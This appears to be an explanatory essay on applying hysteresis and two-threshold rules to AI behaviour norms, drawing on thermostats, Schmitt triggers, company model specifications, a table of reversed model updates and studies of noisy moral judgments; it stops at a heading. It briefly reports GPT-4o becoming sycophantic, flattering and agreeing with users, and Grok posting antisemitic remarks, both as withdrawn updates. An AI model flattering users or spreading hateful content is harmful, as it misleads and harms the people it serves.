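# Hysteresis and deadband thresholds to prevent oscillating AI norms

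## How two thresholds stop a switch from going back and forth

A system has hysteresis when its present state depends on its past inputs as well as its present one. Engineers build hysteresis into thermostats, alarms and electronic circuits so that a device with two states does not flip between them every time its input wavers. The same idea could be applied to a norm for an AI system, meaning a rule about what the system does or refuses in a class of cases. For example, people disagree about whether a chatbot should imitate a user's dead relative, and their opinions change. If the developer ties the norm to public or expert opinion, small movements in a survey could make the chatbot refuse in March, agree in April and refuse again in May.

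That is the typical trouble with a contested norm, one on which informed people are so divided that measured support lies near the point of decision. The number that the updating rule reads, such as the share of people surveyed who favour the norm, is the support signal. Under a single-threshold rule the norm is in force whenever the signal is above one fixed value. A two-threshold rule has an upper value for adopting the norm and a lower one for withdrawing it, and in between it leaves things as they are. (Real norms have exceptions and degrees. Treating a norm as simply in force or not is a simplification, but it is what makes the comparison with a switch possible.)

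### The thermostat

The simplest kind of thermostat has one set point. In *Relay Control*, a set of course notes built around a small laboratory heater, a program measures the temperature every second and turns the heater fully on if the reading is below 40 °C and off otherwise. If the reading is 39.9 °C, the heater comes on, the sensor soon warms to 40.1 °C, the heater goes off, the sensor cools, and the cycle repeats. *Relay Control* calls this chattering and gives two causes. One is a system that responds strongly to the heater, as in this case. The other is sensor noise. If the readings vary by a fifth of a degree, they will fall on both sides of 40 °C even when the true temperature is steady near 40 °C, and each crossing will switch the heater on or off.

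Frequent starts wear out the moving parts of a home heating system. Google tells owners of its thermostats that this is why they have a built-in delay before the heating comes on.

*Relay Control* describes one way to prevent rapid switching, which is to add a tolerance, *d*, on either side of the set point. With a set point of 40 and a *d* of 0.5, the heater turns on at 39.5 or below and off at 40.5 or above. Between those temperatures, the program leaves the heater as it was a second earlier. The heater still cycles, but less often, because the temperature has to rise or fall a full degree between switches. The notes give 0.5 to 1 °F as the usual tolerance for home heating.

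The temperature alone doesn't determine whether the heater is on. At 40.2 °C, the heater is off if the temperature is falling from 40.5 °C and on if it is rising from 39.5 °C. In one exercise in the notes, students sketch heater power as a function of temperature and then explain why they cannot draw a unique graph.

### The Schmitt trigger

Otto Schmitt, then an American graduate student, invented an electronic circuit with this behaviour in 1934, drawing on a study of nerve impulses in squid. *Operational Amplifier Circuits* (Chaniotakis and Cory, 2006) introduces the circuit with the example of a smoke alarm. The alarm compares two voltages using a comparator, an amplifier with so much gain (about 200,000 in this example) that a difference of 50 millionths of a volt drives its output to one extreme or the other. One voltage comes from a light sensor in a sealed chamber and stays fixed.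 The other comes from a sensor in an open chamber and rises as smoke dims the light. The comparator turns the alarm on when the second voltage exceeds the first. If somebody fans the air, the second voltage dips below the fixed voltage and the alarm stops, then starts again when the smoke drifts back, even though there is smoke in the room the whole time.

Schmitt's circuit cures this with positive feedback. It returns a fraction of its own output to the input that serves as the reference, so that each switch moves the reference away from the signal. In the simplest version two resistors, $R_1$ and $R_2$, fix the fraction. The output has only a high value $V_H$ and a low value $V_L$, so the reference has only two values as well:

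$$V_{TU}=V_H\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2},\qquad V_{TL}=V_L\frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

If the outputs are plus and minus 10 volts and $R_2$ is nine times $R_1$, the reference is +1 volt while the output is high. This version of the circuit is inverting, so when the input rises past +1 volt, the output drops to −10 volts and the reference to −1 volt. An input that has only just passed +1 volt must then fall to −1 volt to switch the output back. A dip of less than 2 volts does not change the output, and Chaniotakis and Cory equate this distance between the thresholds with the circuit's immunity to noise. When the input is between the thresholds, the output may be high or low, so anyone analysing the circuit has to start by assuming one or the other.

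### The rule for a norm

Let $s_t$ be the support signal at reading $t$, and let $n_t$ be 1 if the norm is in force after that reading and 0 if it is not. With an adoption threshold $U$ and a lower withdrawal threshold $L$, the rule is

$$n_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_t>U\\ 0 & \text{if } s_t<L\\ n_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The range from $L$ to $U$ is the band, and $U-L$ is its width. If the width is zero, the rule becomes the single-threshold rule, except for readings exactly at the threshold. The heater follows the same rule with on and off swapped, since it turns on when its reading is low.

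The third line stops the norm from switching back and forth. It refers to $n_{t-1}$, so whoever runs the rule has to store the last state, because the latest survey alone is not enough to work out what the AI system should do. The heater program keeps that state in a variable, the Schmitt trigger holds it in its output voltage, and a developer could keep it in a written policy. This stored state is the memory that the word hysteresis refers to, since earlier readings can affect the present norm only through it. The initial state, $n_0$, must come from outside the rule.

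While the signal is in the band, the rule keeps the incumbent norm, the one now in force. Two developers with the same thresholds and the same current survey results can therefore follow opposite norms because last year's results differed. This path dependence creates a risk of entrenchment, where a norm has an advantage because it is the incumbent rather than because the evidence favours it.

For the norm to switch twice in a row, one reading must be above $U$ and another below $L$, so between the two switches the signal must move by more than the width of the band. If every reading after some date stays within a range narrower than the band, the norm changes at most once after that date.

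The guarantee can also be stated in terms of time. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that when a smoothly varying score controls a switch between two modes, a hysteresis band ensures a minimum time between switches, because the score takes time to cross the band. If support could move by at most two points a month, a ten-point band would keep reversals at least five months apart. For raw poll readings, only the guarantee about distance holds, because sampling error can make two surveys taken on the same day differ by several points.

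### Ten readings

Suppose support for a norm in ten successive surveys is 48, 52, 49, 51, 53, 47, 52, 49, 56 and 61 per cent. The table shows the norm's state after each survey under a single threshold of 50, and under thresholds of 55 and 45 from each of the two possible starting states.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support (%) | 48 | 52 | 49 | 51 | 53 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 56 | 61 |
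| Threshold 50, norm off at the start | off | on | off | on | on | off | on | off | on | on |
| Thresholds 55 and 45, norm off at the start | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | off | on | on |
| Thresholds 55 and 45, norm on at the start | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | on |

If the norm is off at the start, the single threshold switches it seven times and the pair of thresholds switches it once. Most of the seven switches look like responses to sampling error. A random survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way when opinion is evenly split, and the first eight readings all lie between 47 and 53. Opinion may not have moved at all during those readings, yet the single threshold changed the norm six times. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the readings of 56 and 61.

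The two-threshold rule adopts the norm at the ninth reading, whereas the single threshold first adopted it at the second. In general, a band between thresholds delays the response to real change. The bottom row shows path dependence, meaning that the result depends on whether the norm was in force at the start. No reading falls below 45, so a norm that began in force stays in force. Two chatbots that follow the same rule but start in different states would therefore behave in opposite ways for the first eight surveys.

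*Relay Control* also describes another way to reduce chattering: a deadtime, which is a fixed period after each switch during which no further switch may happen. Freezing the norm for three readings after every change, with the single threshold at 50, cuts the seven switches to three. But those three are no better founded, because the freeze holds whatever state the noise happened to produce.

A persistence requirement instead applies before the switch, so the norm changes only after the signal has stayed past a threshold for a set time or number of readings. If the requirement is two readings in a row on the other side of 50, the same surveys produce one switch, at the fifth reading. This is earlier than with the band, but the switch depends on readings of 51 and 53, which surveys of an evenly split public could easily produce. A developer could also combine the two methods by requiring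 several readings in a row beyond the edge of a band.

### Deadbands with and without memory

The vocabulary is loose. Google gives "maintenance band", "deadband", "differential" and "temperature swing" as names for the same thing. In engineering more broadly, a deadband is a range of input over which a device does not respond, which need not involve memory. For example, a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling might heat below 18 °C and cool above 24 °C. At 21 °C it does neither, regardless of earlier temperatures.

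A deadband for a norm would add a third state. Between 45 and 55 per cent, the developer would have no rule either way and might leave the matter to the business that deploys the chatbot. This prevents small movements from reversing the norm outright, but it does not stop the chattering, because each edge of the deadband is still a single threshold. Readings of 54, 56, 54 and 56 would take the chatbot from no rule to the norm, back to no rule, and to the norm again. With hysteresis, the norm would come into force at the first 56 and stay in force through the later readings.

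### What carries over to norms

The signal is noisy in both cases. Surveys have sampling error, and people's moral judgements are themselves unstable over time, a problem that *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines for AI systems trained on human feedback. Switching also takes work in both cases, because users who have built habits or products around one behaviour have to adjust, and the developer has to change and retest the model.

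A smoke alarm is in one way a better model than a thermostat for a norm that follows opinion. A furnace changes the temperature that its thermostat measures, so it keeps cycling for as long as the weather is cold, but an alarm has no effect on the smoke. The norm resembles the alarm as long as the AI system has little influence on what people think, which may not be true of a widely used system.

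The thermostat analogy fails because people disagree about what the right norm is. Once somebody sets a thermostat to 20 °C, whether the room is too cold is a matter of fact. The band around that temperature is harmless, because nobody much minds whether the furnace is running when the room is half a degree off. Support of 50 per cent, however, is not a correct value that the rule tries to hold, and a majority can be wrong. The band can also do harm, since one of the two possible norms may be a serious mistake that the rule then keeps in place. A developer can use engineering to predict how a given pair of thresholds will behave, but not to decide whether opinion should settle the matter or where the middle of the band should lie.

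The two-threshold norm is a design idea borrowed from engineering, and no AI developer appears to have published such a rule for its norms. Robot navigation uses similar devices for the simpler task of stopping a robot from switching back and forth between plans. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a simulated robot with two equally good corridors to its goal. It replans at every step, and a rounding error is enough to change which corridor ranks higher, so its first move can alternate between right and up while nothing around it changes. The remedies include committing briefly to the chosen plan and requiring a rival plan to be better by a set margin before the robot switches.

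The nearest work from an AI developer comes from three researchers at Google DeepMind, and it uses averaging where an engineer might have used a band. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants that track their users' changing values. At each step the assistant's estimate $M$ moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the values $V$ that the user now holds:

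$$M(t+1)=(1-\lambda)M(t)+\lambda V(t)$$

The main worry in that paper is that an assistant will update too slowly and hold people to their old values. Faster updating helps in the model, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment may lead to oscillation in practice. That could happen with the ten survey readings if a developer averaged them this way and applied a single threshold of 50. If the average starts at the first reading, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives one switch, at the tenth survey, while a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives five switches.

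Tomašev and colleagues also concede that their model does not distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, such as an erosion of human rights protections. A two-threshold rule has the same limitation, because it responds only to how far support has moved, not why.

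## How AI companies change their models' norms, and which changes were reversed

A two-threshold rule is worth having only if AI norms go back and forth. The ten-survey example assumed a developer who checks a number after each survey and switches the norm to match. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft instead describe writing a document about how their models should behave, revising it from time to time, and training models towards it. Behaviour also changes between revisions, sometimes by accident, and most of the known reversals undid such changes.

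### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. It contains hard rules and a larger set of defaults, and users and businesses building on the models can override only the defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group from several departments approves the final text. Most updates start from public complaints or confusion, problems staff notice in testing, changes in safety policy, or new products.

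Public opinion has no fixed weight in this process. Before revising its Model Spec in February 2025, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that early results led to some changes, although the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The company used public input again for an update that September. It did not say either time what level of public support would lead it to add or remove a rule.

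OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and a major revision on 12 February 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists further updates on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The gaps between these versions range from about six weeks to nine months. There may have been other updates, because OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for each one.

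Most of the logged updates added or clarified rules. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the chatbot. A company can also drop a norm without changing its mind about it, as OpenAI has done when models improved. An early version advised models to show their work before answering a hard calculation. Newer models learn to do this in training, and the August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models that predate such training.

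One of OpenAI's stated criteria for a good Model Spec is that it can evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target". This is close to the problem that hysteresis solves, but the company specifies no mechanism for meeting the criterion.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published the first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it 32 months later, on 21 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one of the main reasons was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. The new constitution mainly changed the method. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and keep only a small set of things that Claude should never do. A contested norm may therefore not appear in the text as an on-or-off rule, which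 makes a reversal harder to spot.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance consistent with it. Anthropic staff and several Claude models contributed to the document. The company expects to change it in important ways and thinks parts of it will probably look misguided later.

People disagree about how Anthropic should change Claude's constitution. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, says the document's importance will depend partly on future amendments and on who gets to influence it. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* proposes that Anthropic commit to consulting Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to saying publicly if it overrides either of them. The essay rejects anything as demanding as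 the US constitution's requirement that three quarters of the states approve an amendment.

A requirement like that works as a two-threshold rule. Suppose that any change to a norm needs the votes of three quarters of a panel, and that everyone votes. The panel adopts the norm when support reaches 75 per cent and withdraws it only when support falls to 25 per cent, because opposition has then reached 75. The band between the two thresholds is 50 points wide. A duty to consult slows changes down and makes them visible but creates no such band, so Anthropic could still adopt a norm when opinion was narrowly in favour and drop it a year later when opinion was narrowly against.

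Training also delays the effect of a revised norm on behaviour. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write training data for future versions. OpenAI likewise warns that training may lag behind the Model Spec, which it usually writes to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. These lags limit how fast a written norm can flip in practice but, like the deadtime in a heater program, don't make any particular switch better justified.

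### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. The draft took five to six months to write, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) reports that the company opened a six-week public consultation and intends to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027.

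Some of the draft's red lines are hardly contested, such as the ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, but others could become contested. For example, the draft forbids models to provide exploit code, which attackers use to break into computers but defenders also write to test their own systems. Support for that rule might well change as people see what it prevents and what it hinders.

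Microsoft asked for comments on the code before using it to develop models, which gives critics a chance to change a norm before anyone depends on it. But a single consultation measures opinion only once. To find out whether support had really changed, Microsoft would have to ask a comparable group the same questions again and account for how much people's moral answers vary from one occasion to the next.

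### What counts as going back and forth

AI companies sometimes reverse a change to correct a mistake, because the change did not work as intended or its results were bad by standards the company already held. In other cases, the change was what the company intended, but pressure from users, regulators or investors has since shifted.

An oscillation requires at least two reversals on the same question. For example, a company moves from A to B, returns to A, and then goes back to B. A single reversal is not enough, because then every faulty software update that a company withdrew would count as an oscillation.

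Setting one threshold for changing a norm and another for changing it back helps prevent oscillation. It would be a poor way to handle mistakes, because a company that has released a harmful update should withdraw it at once and not wait for the evidence to cross the second threshold. It also would not help much when pressure has shifted permanently, since the norm would still change, only later.

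### The cases

The table lists six reversals from 2025 and 2026. The dates for OpenAI's models come from its release notes.

| Change | Made | Undone | Time between | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o uses more emoji | 29 January 2025 | 27 March 2025 | 57 days | Correction |
| GPT-4o becomes too agreeable | 25 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 4 days | Correction |
| o4-mini gives answers of a different length | about 1 June 2025 | 6 June 2025 | under a week | Correction |
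| Grok gets permission to be "politically incorrect" | about 6 July 2025 | 8 July 2025 | about 2 days | Correction |
| OpenAI promises erotica for verified adults | 14 October 2025 | March 2026 | about 5 months | Changing pressure |
| GPT-5.2 thinks for less time on its "Extended" setting | 10 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | 25 days | Correction |

The best-known reversal is that of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the model to be more proactive and better at guiding conversations. It withdrew the update four days after release because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too much. In a post that May, the company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes in the update had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy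 in check.

The norm had not changed. Models were already supposed to avoid sycophancy under the February 2025 Model Spec, so OpenAI was bringing the model back to its own rule. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version, so an updating rule with user approval as its only support signal, whether it used one threshold or two, could have kept the sycophantic model in place.

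Two of the other corrections were more routine. OpenAI rolled back the o4-mini update, which was supposed to improve the length of answers, after automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. Engineers also deliberately shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings, because users preferred faster responses, and accidentally shortened it on a third, which OpenAI then restored. On 3 February it made another small cut to one of the first two settings, so its deliberate changes had all gone in the same direction. OpenAI says it adjusts these settings periodically, based on experiments, to balance speed against quality. This process is much more like a thermostat than the procedures for revising the Model Spec are, and oscillation could plausibly start there.

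The Grok case is harder to classify. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it replies to posts on the social network X. In early July 2025 xAI added a line to Grok's standing instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI removed the line. In an apology on 12 July, xAI said the main cause was instead a software update that had exposed Grok to outdated instructions for 16 hours and led it to echo users' extremist posts. Public anger hastened the removal, but xAI treated the posts as a malfunction and did not defend them as a policy, so the case belongs with the corrections. Musk still wanted a less politically cautious chatbot after the episode, so the same question could easily come up again.

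By January 2026, OpenAI let users set its chatbot's warmth and emoji use in a menu, so it no longer had to choose one setting for everyone. This works for style. It would not work for a norm that protects other people, such as refusing to help with stalking, because the users who want to turn that norm off are the ones it is meant to restrain.

### Adult content

OpenAI has changed its position on sexual content more than once. In the first Model Spec, published in May 2024, OpenAI instructed its models not to produce such content but said it was exploring whether to allow it in suitable settings. The February 2025 revision permitted erotica in some contexts, including creative ones. On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. The feature did not launch that month, and in March 2026 the Financial Times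 reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

If every announcement counts as a position, OpenAI went from no to a qualified yes, then to a fuller yes, and then partly back. Only the last change was a reversal, and it concerned a plan that had not taken effect. The company had faced complaints from adult users about restrictions and concerns from others about children and people in distress.

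OpenAI resolved part of this conflict by setting different norms for different ages. In December 2025, two months after the promise to adults, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that require the model to refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay. Rules that differ by age can satisfy two groups who would otherwise keep pushing the company to change a single rule, if the company can tell how old its users are.

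### Two candidates for oscillation

The clearest repeated reversals concern whether ChatGPT offers GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from the menu when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and after they protested, OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, the second reversal in just over six months.

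This was a decision about which products to sell, though, rather than a norm about what a model does or refuses. Two thresholds would probably not have prevented the retirement. When OpenAI announced it, the company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so the withdrawal threshold would have had to be below that to keep the model.

Tone is the other possible case of oscillation. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February, 19 days later, it made the same model's responses "more measured and grounded in tone". On 28 May it made a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, more natural in everyday conversation. These updates would be reversals if tone were a single scale from formal to friendly, but a response can be both conversational and measured, and OpenAI did not say that any of the updates undid another. Without measurements of the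 models' tone before and after each update, we can't tell whether it oscillated.

None of the six reversals in the table is an oscillation, and neither candidate is a confirmed one. This evidence does not clearly show that AI companies have had the problem the two-threshold rule is meant to prevent.

That is not very reassuring, because an oscillation needs at least three changes to the same norm, and Anthropic has replaced its constitution only once. Behaviour also changes far more often than the documents do. OpenAI's log lists five updates to the style of its default models between 22 January and 28 May 2026. Companies cannot always describe what they have changed, either. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it admitted that it did not yet have a good way to measure and explain how the responses differed. A norm could have changed back and forth in such updates without any log recording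 it.

### Whether reversing a norm is harder than keeping it

None of the three companies appears to have published a procedure that requires stronger evidence or wider agreement to reverse a norm than to keep it. Users and businesses that build on OpenAI's models cannot override the Model Spec's hard rules, but OpenAI can rewrite them through the same process as any other rule. The red lines in Microsoft's draft likewise bind the people who use and deploy its models, and Gibson and Reuters mention no special majority or waiting period for changing those lines.

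Publishing norms makes them somewhat harder to change. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. Some of its rules are also public promises, such as never using its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. Breaking that promise would embarrass the company. That risk discourages a change, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how strongly, or how much evidence would outweigh it. Under the published process, OpenAI can approve a norm in one revision and drop it in the next by the same procedure.

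## Telling moral change from noise in people's answers

A developer who ties a norm to opinion needs a number to follow, and none of the three companies has said which number it would use. There are several candidates, and each can change for reasons unrelated to what people think is right.

### What the support signal could be

Users' ratings are the easiest signal to get, because a chatbot company can collect them all day. But people rate a particular answer, not the norm behind it, and their standards may drift. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on training simulated agents from live human feedback, hypothesizes that evaluators reward effort early and expect results later, so the same behaviour can earn a good mark at first and a bad one later. In two of the three games tested, plots showed no clear tendency for similar behaviour to get similar marks. Other causes could produce the same scatter,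 so this is only weak evidence of drift.

Researchers can survey randomly chosen people about the norm itself, but this costs more. Expert panels are knowledgeable, but they are small and their members disagree too. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to choose between two medically reasonable recommendations in each of 50 cases. In 24 of the cases, neither option got more than 70 per cent of the physicians' votes.

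The law is a much steadier signal, since a legislature has to pass a second law to undo the first. But it lags behind opinion, differs between countries and doesn't cover most of what a chatbot does. In a deliberation, a group hears evidence and argues before it votes. This gives the developer reasons as well as a vote count, but the process is slow and the groups are usually small.

### Noise, change and pressure

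Noise is movement in the signal when nobody's settled view has changed. It comes from who happened to be sampled, and from inattention, mood and the wording of the question. A change of view is real if people would still hold the new view if asked again next month. Organised pressure changes the count without changing the opinions of the people the signal is meant to represent.

Suppose an open consultation has drawn 2,000 responses, split evenly, and a campaign then persuades 300 more supporters to write in. Support rises to 56.5 per cent, enough to cross an adoption threshold of 55 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. The same campaign would have little effect on a random survey, because campaigners can't choose who takes part. If the campaign wins over people who used to disagree, that is a real change. Nor can we tell from the volume of a protest, such as the one over GPT-4o,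 how many others agree.

A developer would want to ignore noise, follow real change and discount pressure. A band between two thresholds helps the developer ignore noise, as long as the noise is small compared with the band.

### How often people contradict themselves

*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Vijay Keswani and colleagues at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University, provides the most detailed evidence on noise in individual moral answers. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking habits before diagnosis. The design resembles that of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), whose two experiments had only 30 and 82 participants.

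Each session had 60 choices, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that participants would not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

For each repeated choice, Keswani and colleagues noted which patient a participant usually picked and counted how often the participant picked the other one. On average, participants did so 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They did so least often on the two easiest choices, where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and significantly more often on the four with more even trade-offs. Participants who weighed more features also answered less consistently.

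Participants contradicted themselves most on the choices where they also disagreed most with each other. This is a problem for anyone setting a contested norm, because each person's answers are probably least steady on the questions that divide people.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found a similar figure with different material. They had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, on a seven-point scale, and repeated the questions about a week later. About 14 per cent of the ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Those ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, which is more than a small slip around the middle.

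### Changed reasoning or inconsistent answers

Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session to find out whether participants were changing how they decided. They checked how often one person's models from different sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell as the sessions got further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also split the participants into four groups, dividing them at the median on how steady their answers were and on how steady their fitted models were.

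| Repeated answers | Fitted model | Participants | Across the sessions, they tended to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Changing | 49 | do the same, but from a more complicated start |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | keep weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Changing | 153 | keep weighing many features but change their importance a lot |

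The 55 people whose answers wavered while their fitted models held steady look most like a case of noise. The 49 who simplified their approach look most like people who changed their reasoning, although tiredness could also lead somebody to ignore all but one or two features. The 153 may have thought each case through afresh or answered haphazardly. They decided faster than the 55, which slightly suggests haphazard answers. With only 60 choices per session, inconsistent answers will themselves make a fitted model vary between sessions, so some of the apparent change in reasoning may be noise as well.

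Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network on each participant's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 unstable participants than for the 147 whose answers and models were both steady. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together. For the unstable group, error rates also rose with distance from the training session in three of four tests.

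Keswani and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell which changes to follow from people's choices alone, because the choices don't reveal people's reasons. Their participants were also lay people who judged imaginary patients over about two weeks, which is long enough to measure noise but too short to catch much lasting moral change.

### Why the number of people matters

Suppose the two sides are equal and each person, independently of the others, has a 10 per cent chance of changing a yes-or-no answer between one reading and the next. Most of the changes cancel out, because about as many people move from yes to no as from no to yes. For $N$ people who each change with probability $p$, the net movement in support has a standard deviation of

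$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If each person has a one-in-ten chance of switching their yes-or-no answer when asked again, even though their views haven't changed, the share answering yes will change between readings with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point for 1,000 people and about 7 points for 20. If a panel of 20 starts evenly split, its next reading has roughly a one-in-four chance of falling outside a band from 45 to 55 per cent. For 1,000 people the chance is negligible. An assistant that follows a single user has no other answers to average, so its signal would jump from one extreme to the other one time in ten.

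Ten per cent may be too low for $p$, because somebody who departs from their usual answer a tenth of the time will give different answers on 18 per cent of pairs of occasions. But increasing $p$ to 18 per cent raises the standard deviations only to about 1.2 and 8.6 points, so the number of people matters much more than the exact rate.

In large surveys, sampling new people each time adds more noise than people's inconsistent answers do. When opinion is evenly split, the difference between two separate random samples of 1,000 people has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, which includes the effect of inconsistent answers. Surveying the same 1,000 people again would cut that to about 1 point.

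The cancelling out fails when people change their answers together. Imagine a news story that leads 17 per cent of a norm's opponents to support it and only 3 per cent of its supporters to oppose it. One person in ten has changed their answer, as before, but support can be expected to rise by 7 points, whether the developer asks 20 people or 20 million. If the movements of any two people have a correlation of $\rho$, the formula becomes

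$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

| People asked | Standard deviation if changes are independent | Standard deviation if $\rho$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 9.4 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 6.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 6.7 points |

If changes in different people's answers have a correlation of only 0.05, the average answer in a survey of 1,000 people moves as much as the average of 20 people who change independently. Adding another 9,000 people hardly reduces this movement. A larger sample measures current opinion more precisely, but it doesn't show whether that opinion will last.

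### Noise from the model

Language models can add their own noise in two places. A developer may use a model to produce the support signal, for example by having it sort written comments into those for and against a norm. A model's behaviour can also vary while the written norm stays the same, so that users see a chatbot refuse, agree and refuse again.

Researchers disagree about how large this variation is. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing and has been told to wait for legal review before intervening. They wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the action being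 tested by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the rate changed by more than 50 points in at least one scenario.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found far less variation. Five models each judged ten pairs of reworded scenarios and gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the pairs. Chandak and colleagues gave 12 models the same 50 clinical cases ten times each. Eleven of the models gave identical answers all ten times in at least half of the cases, and the models' answers varied no more on cases that divided the physicians. But repeating a question is an easier test than rewording it, and Madur's ten pairs are too few to rule out a substantial flip rate. Libert and colleagues also used few scenarios, and designed them so that both courses of action were defensible. Rewording is most likely to change a verdict in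 such cases.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, separated the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. They took 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four older models, including GPT-4.1, decide who was at fault. Repeating the identical question produced some disagreement in 4 to 13 per cent of disputes, depending on the model. Trivial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24 per cent, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23 per cent. As with the kidney choices, verdicts changed most in disputes where answers already varied.

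A model's answers also depend on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They used the models' choices to calculate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another. The median exchange rate changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks. A developer who measured a model's judgements in one setting would therefore learn little about its judgements in another.

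Some sensitivity to context is desirable, because people who ignored morally relevant details would be worse judges. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added such details to dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, and most of the resulting shifts across 22 models were between 5 and 15 percentage points. In a small survey of 132 people, willingness to break the rule rose by 12 points when the person affected was someone close, such as a relative, rather than a stranger. Repeated surveys should therefore keep the question fixed, because a new example in it could move support by more than the width of a ten-point band.

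Training a model to be more consistent doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas, with the model itself grading the arguments. After training, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3 per cent. But the model sided with whichever party was telling the story almost as often as before (44 per cent, down from 45), and it picked the right moral for a fable slightly less often (53 per cent, down from 57). A developer who used such a model to measure support would get a steadier number but would have no more reason to trust it.

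### When support jumps

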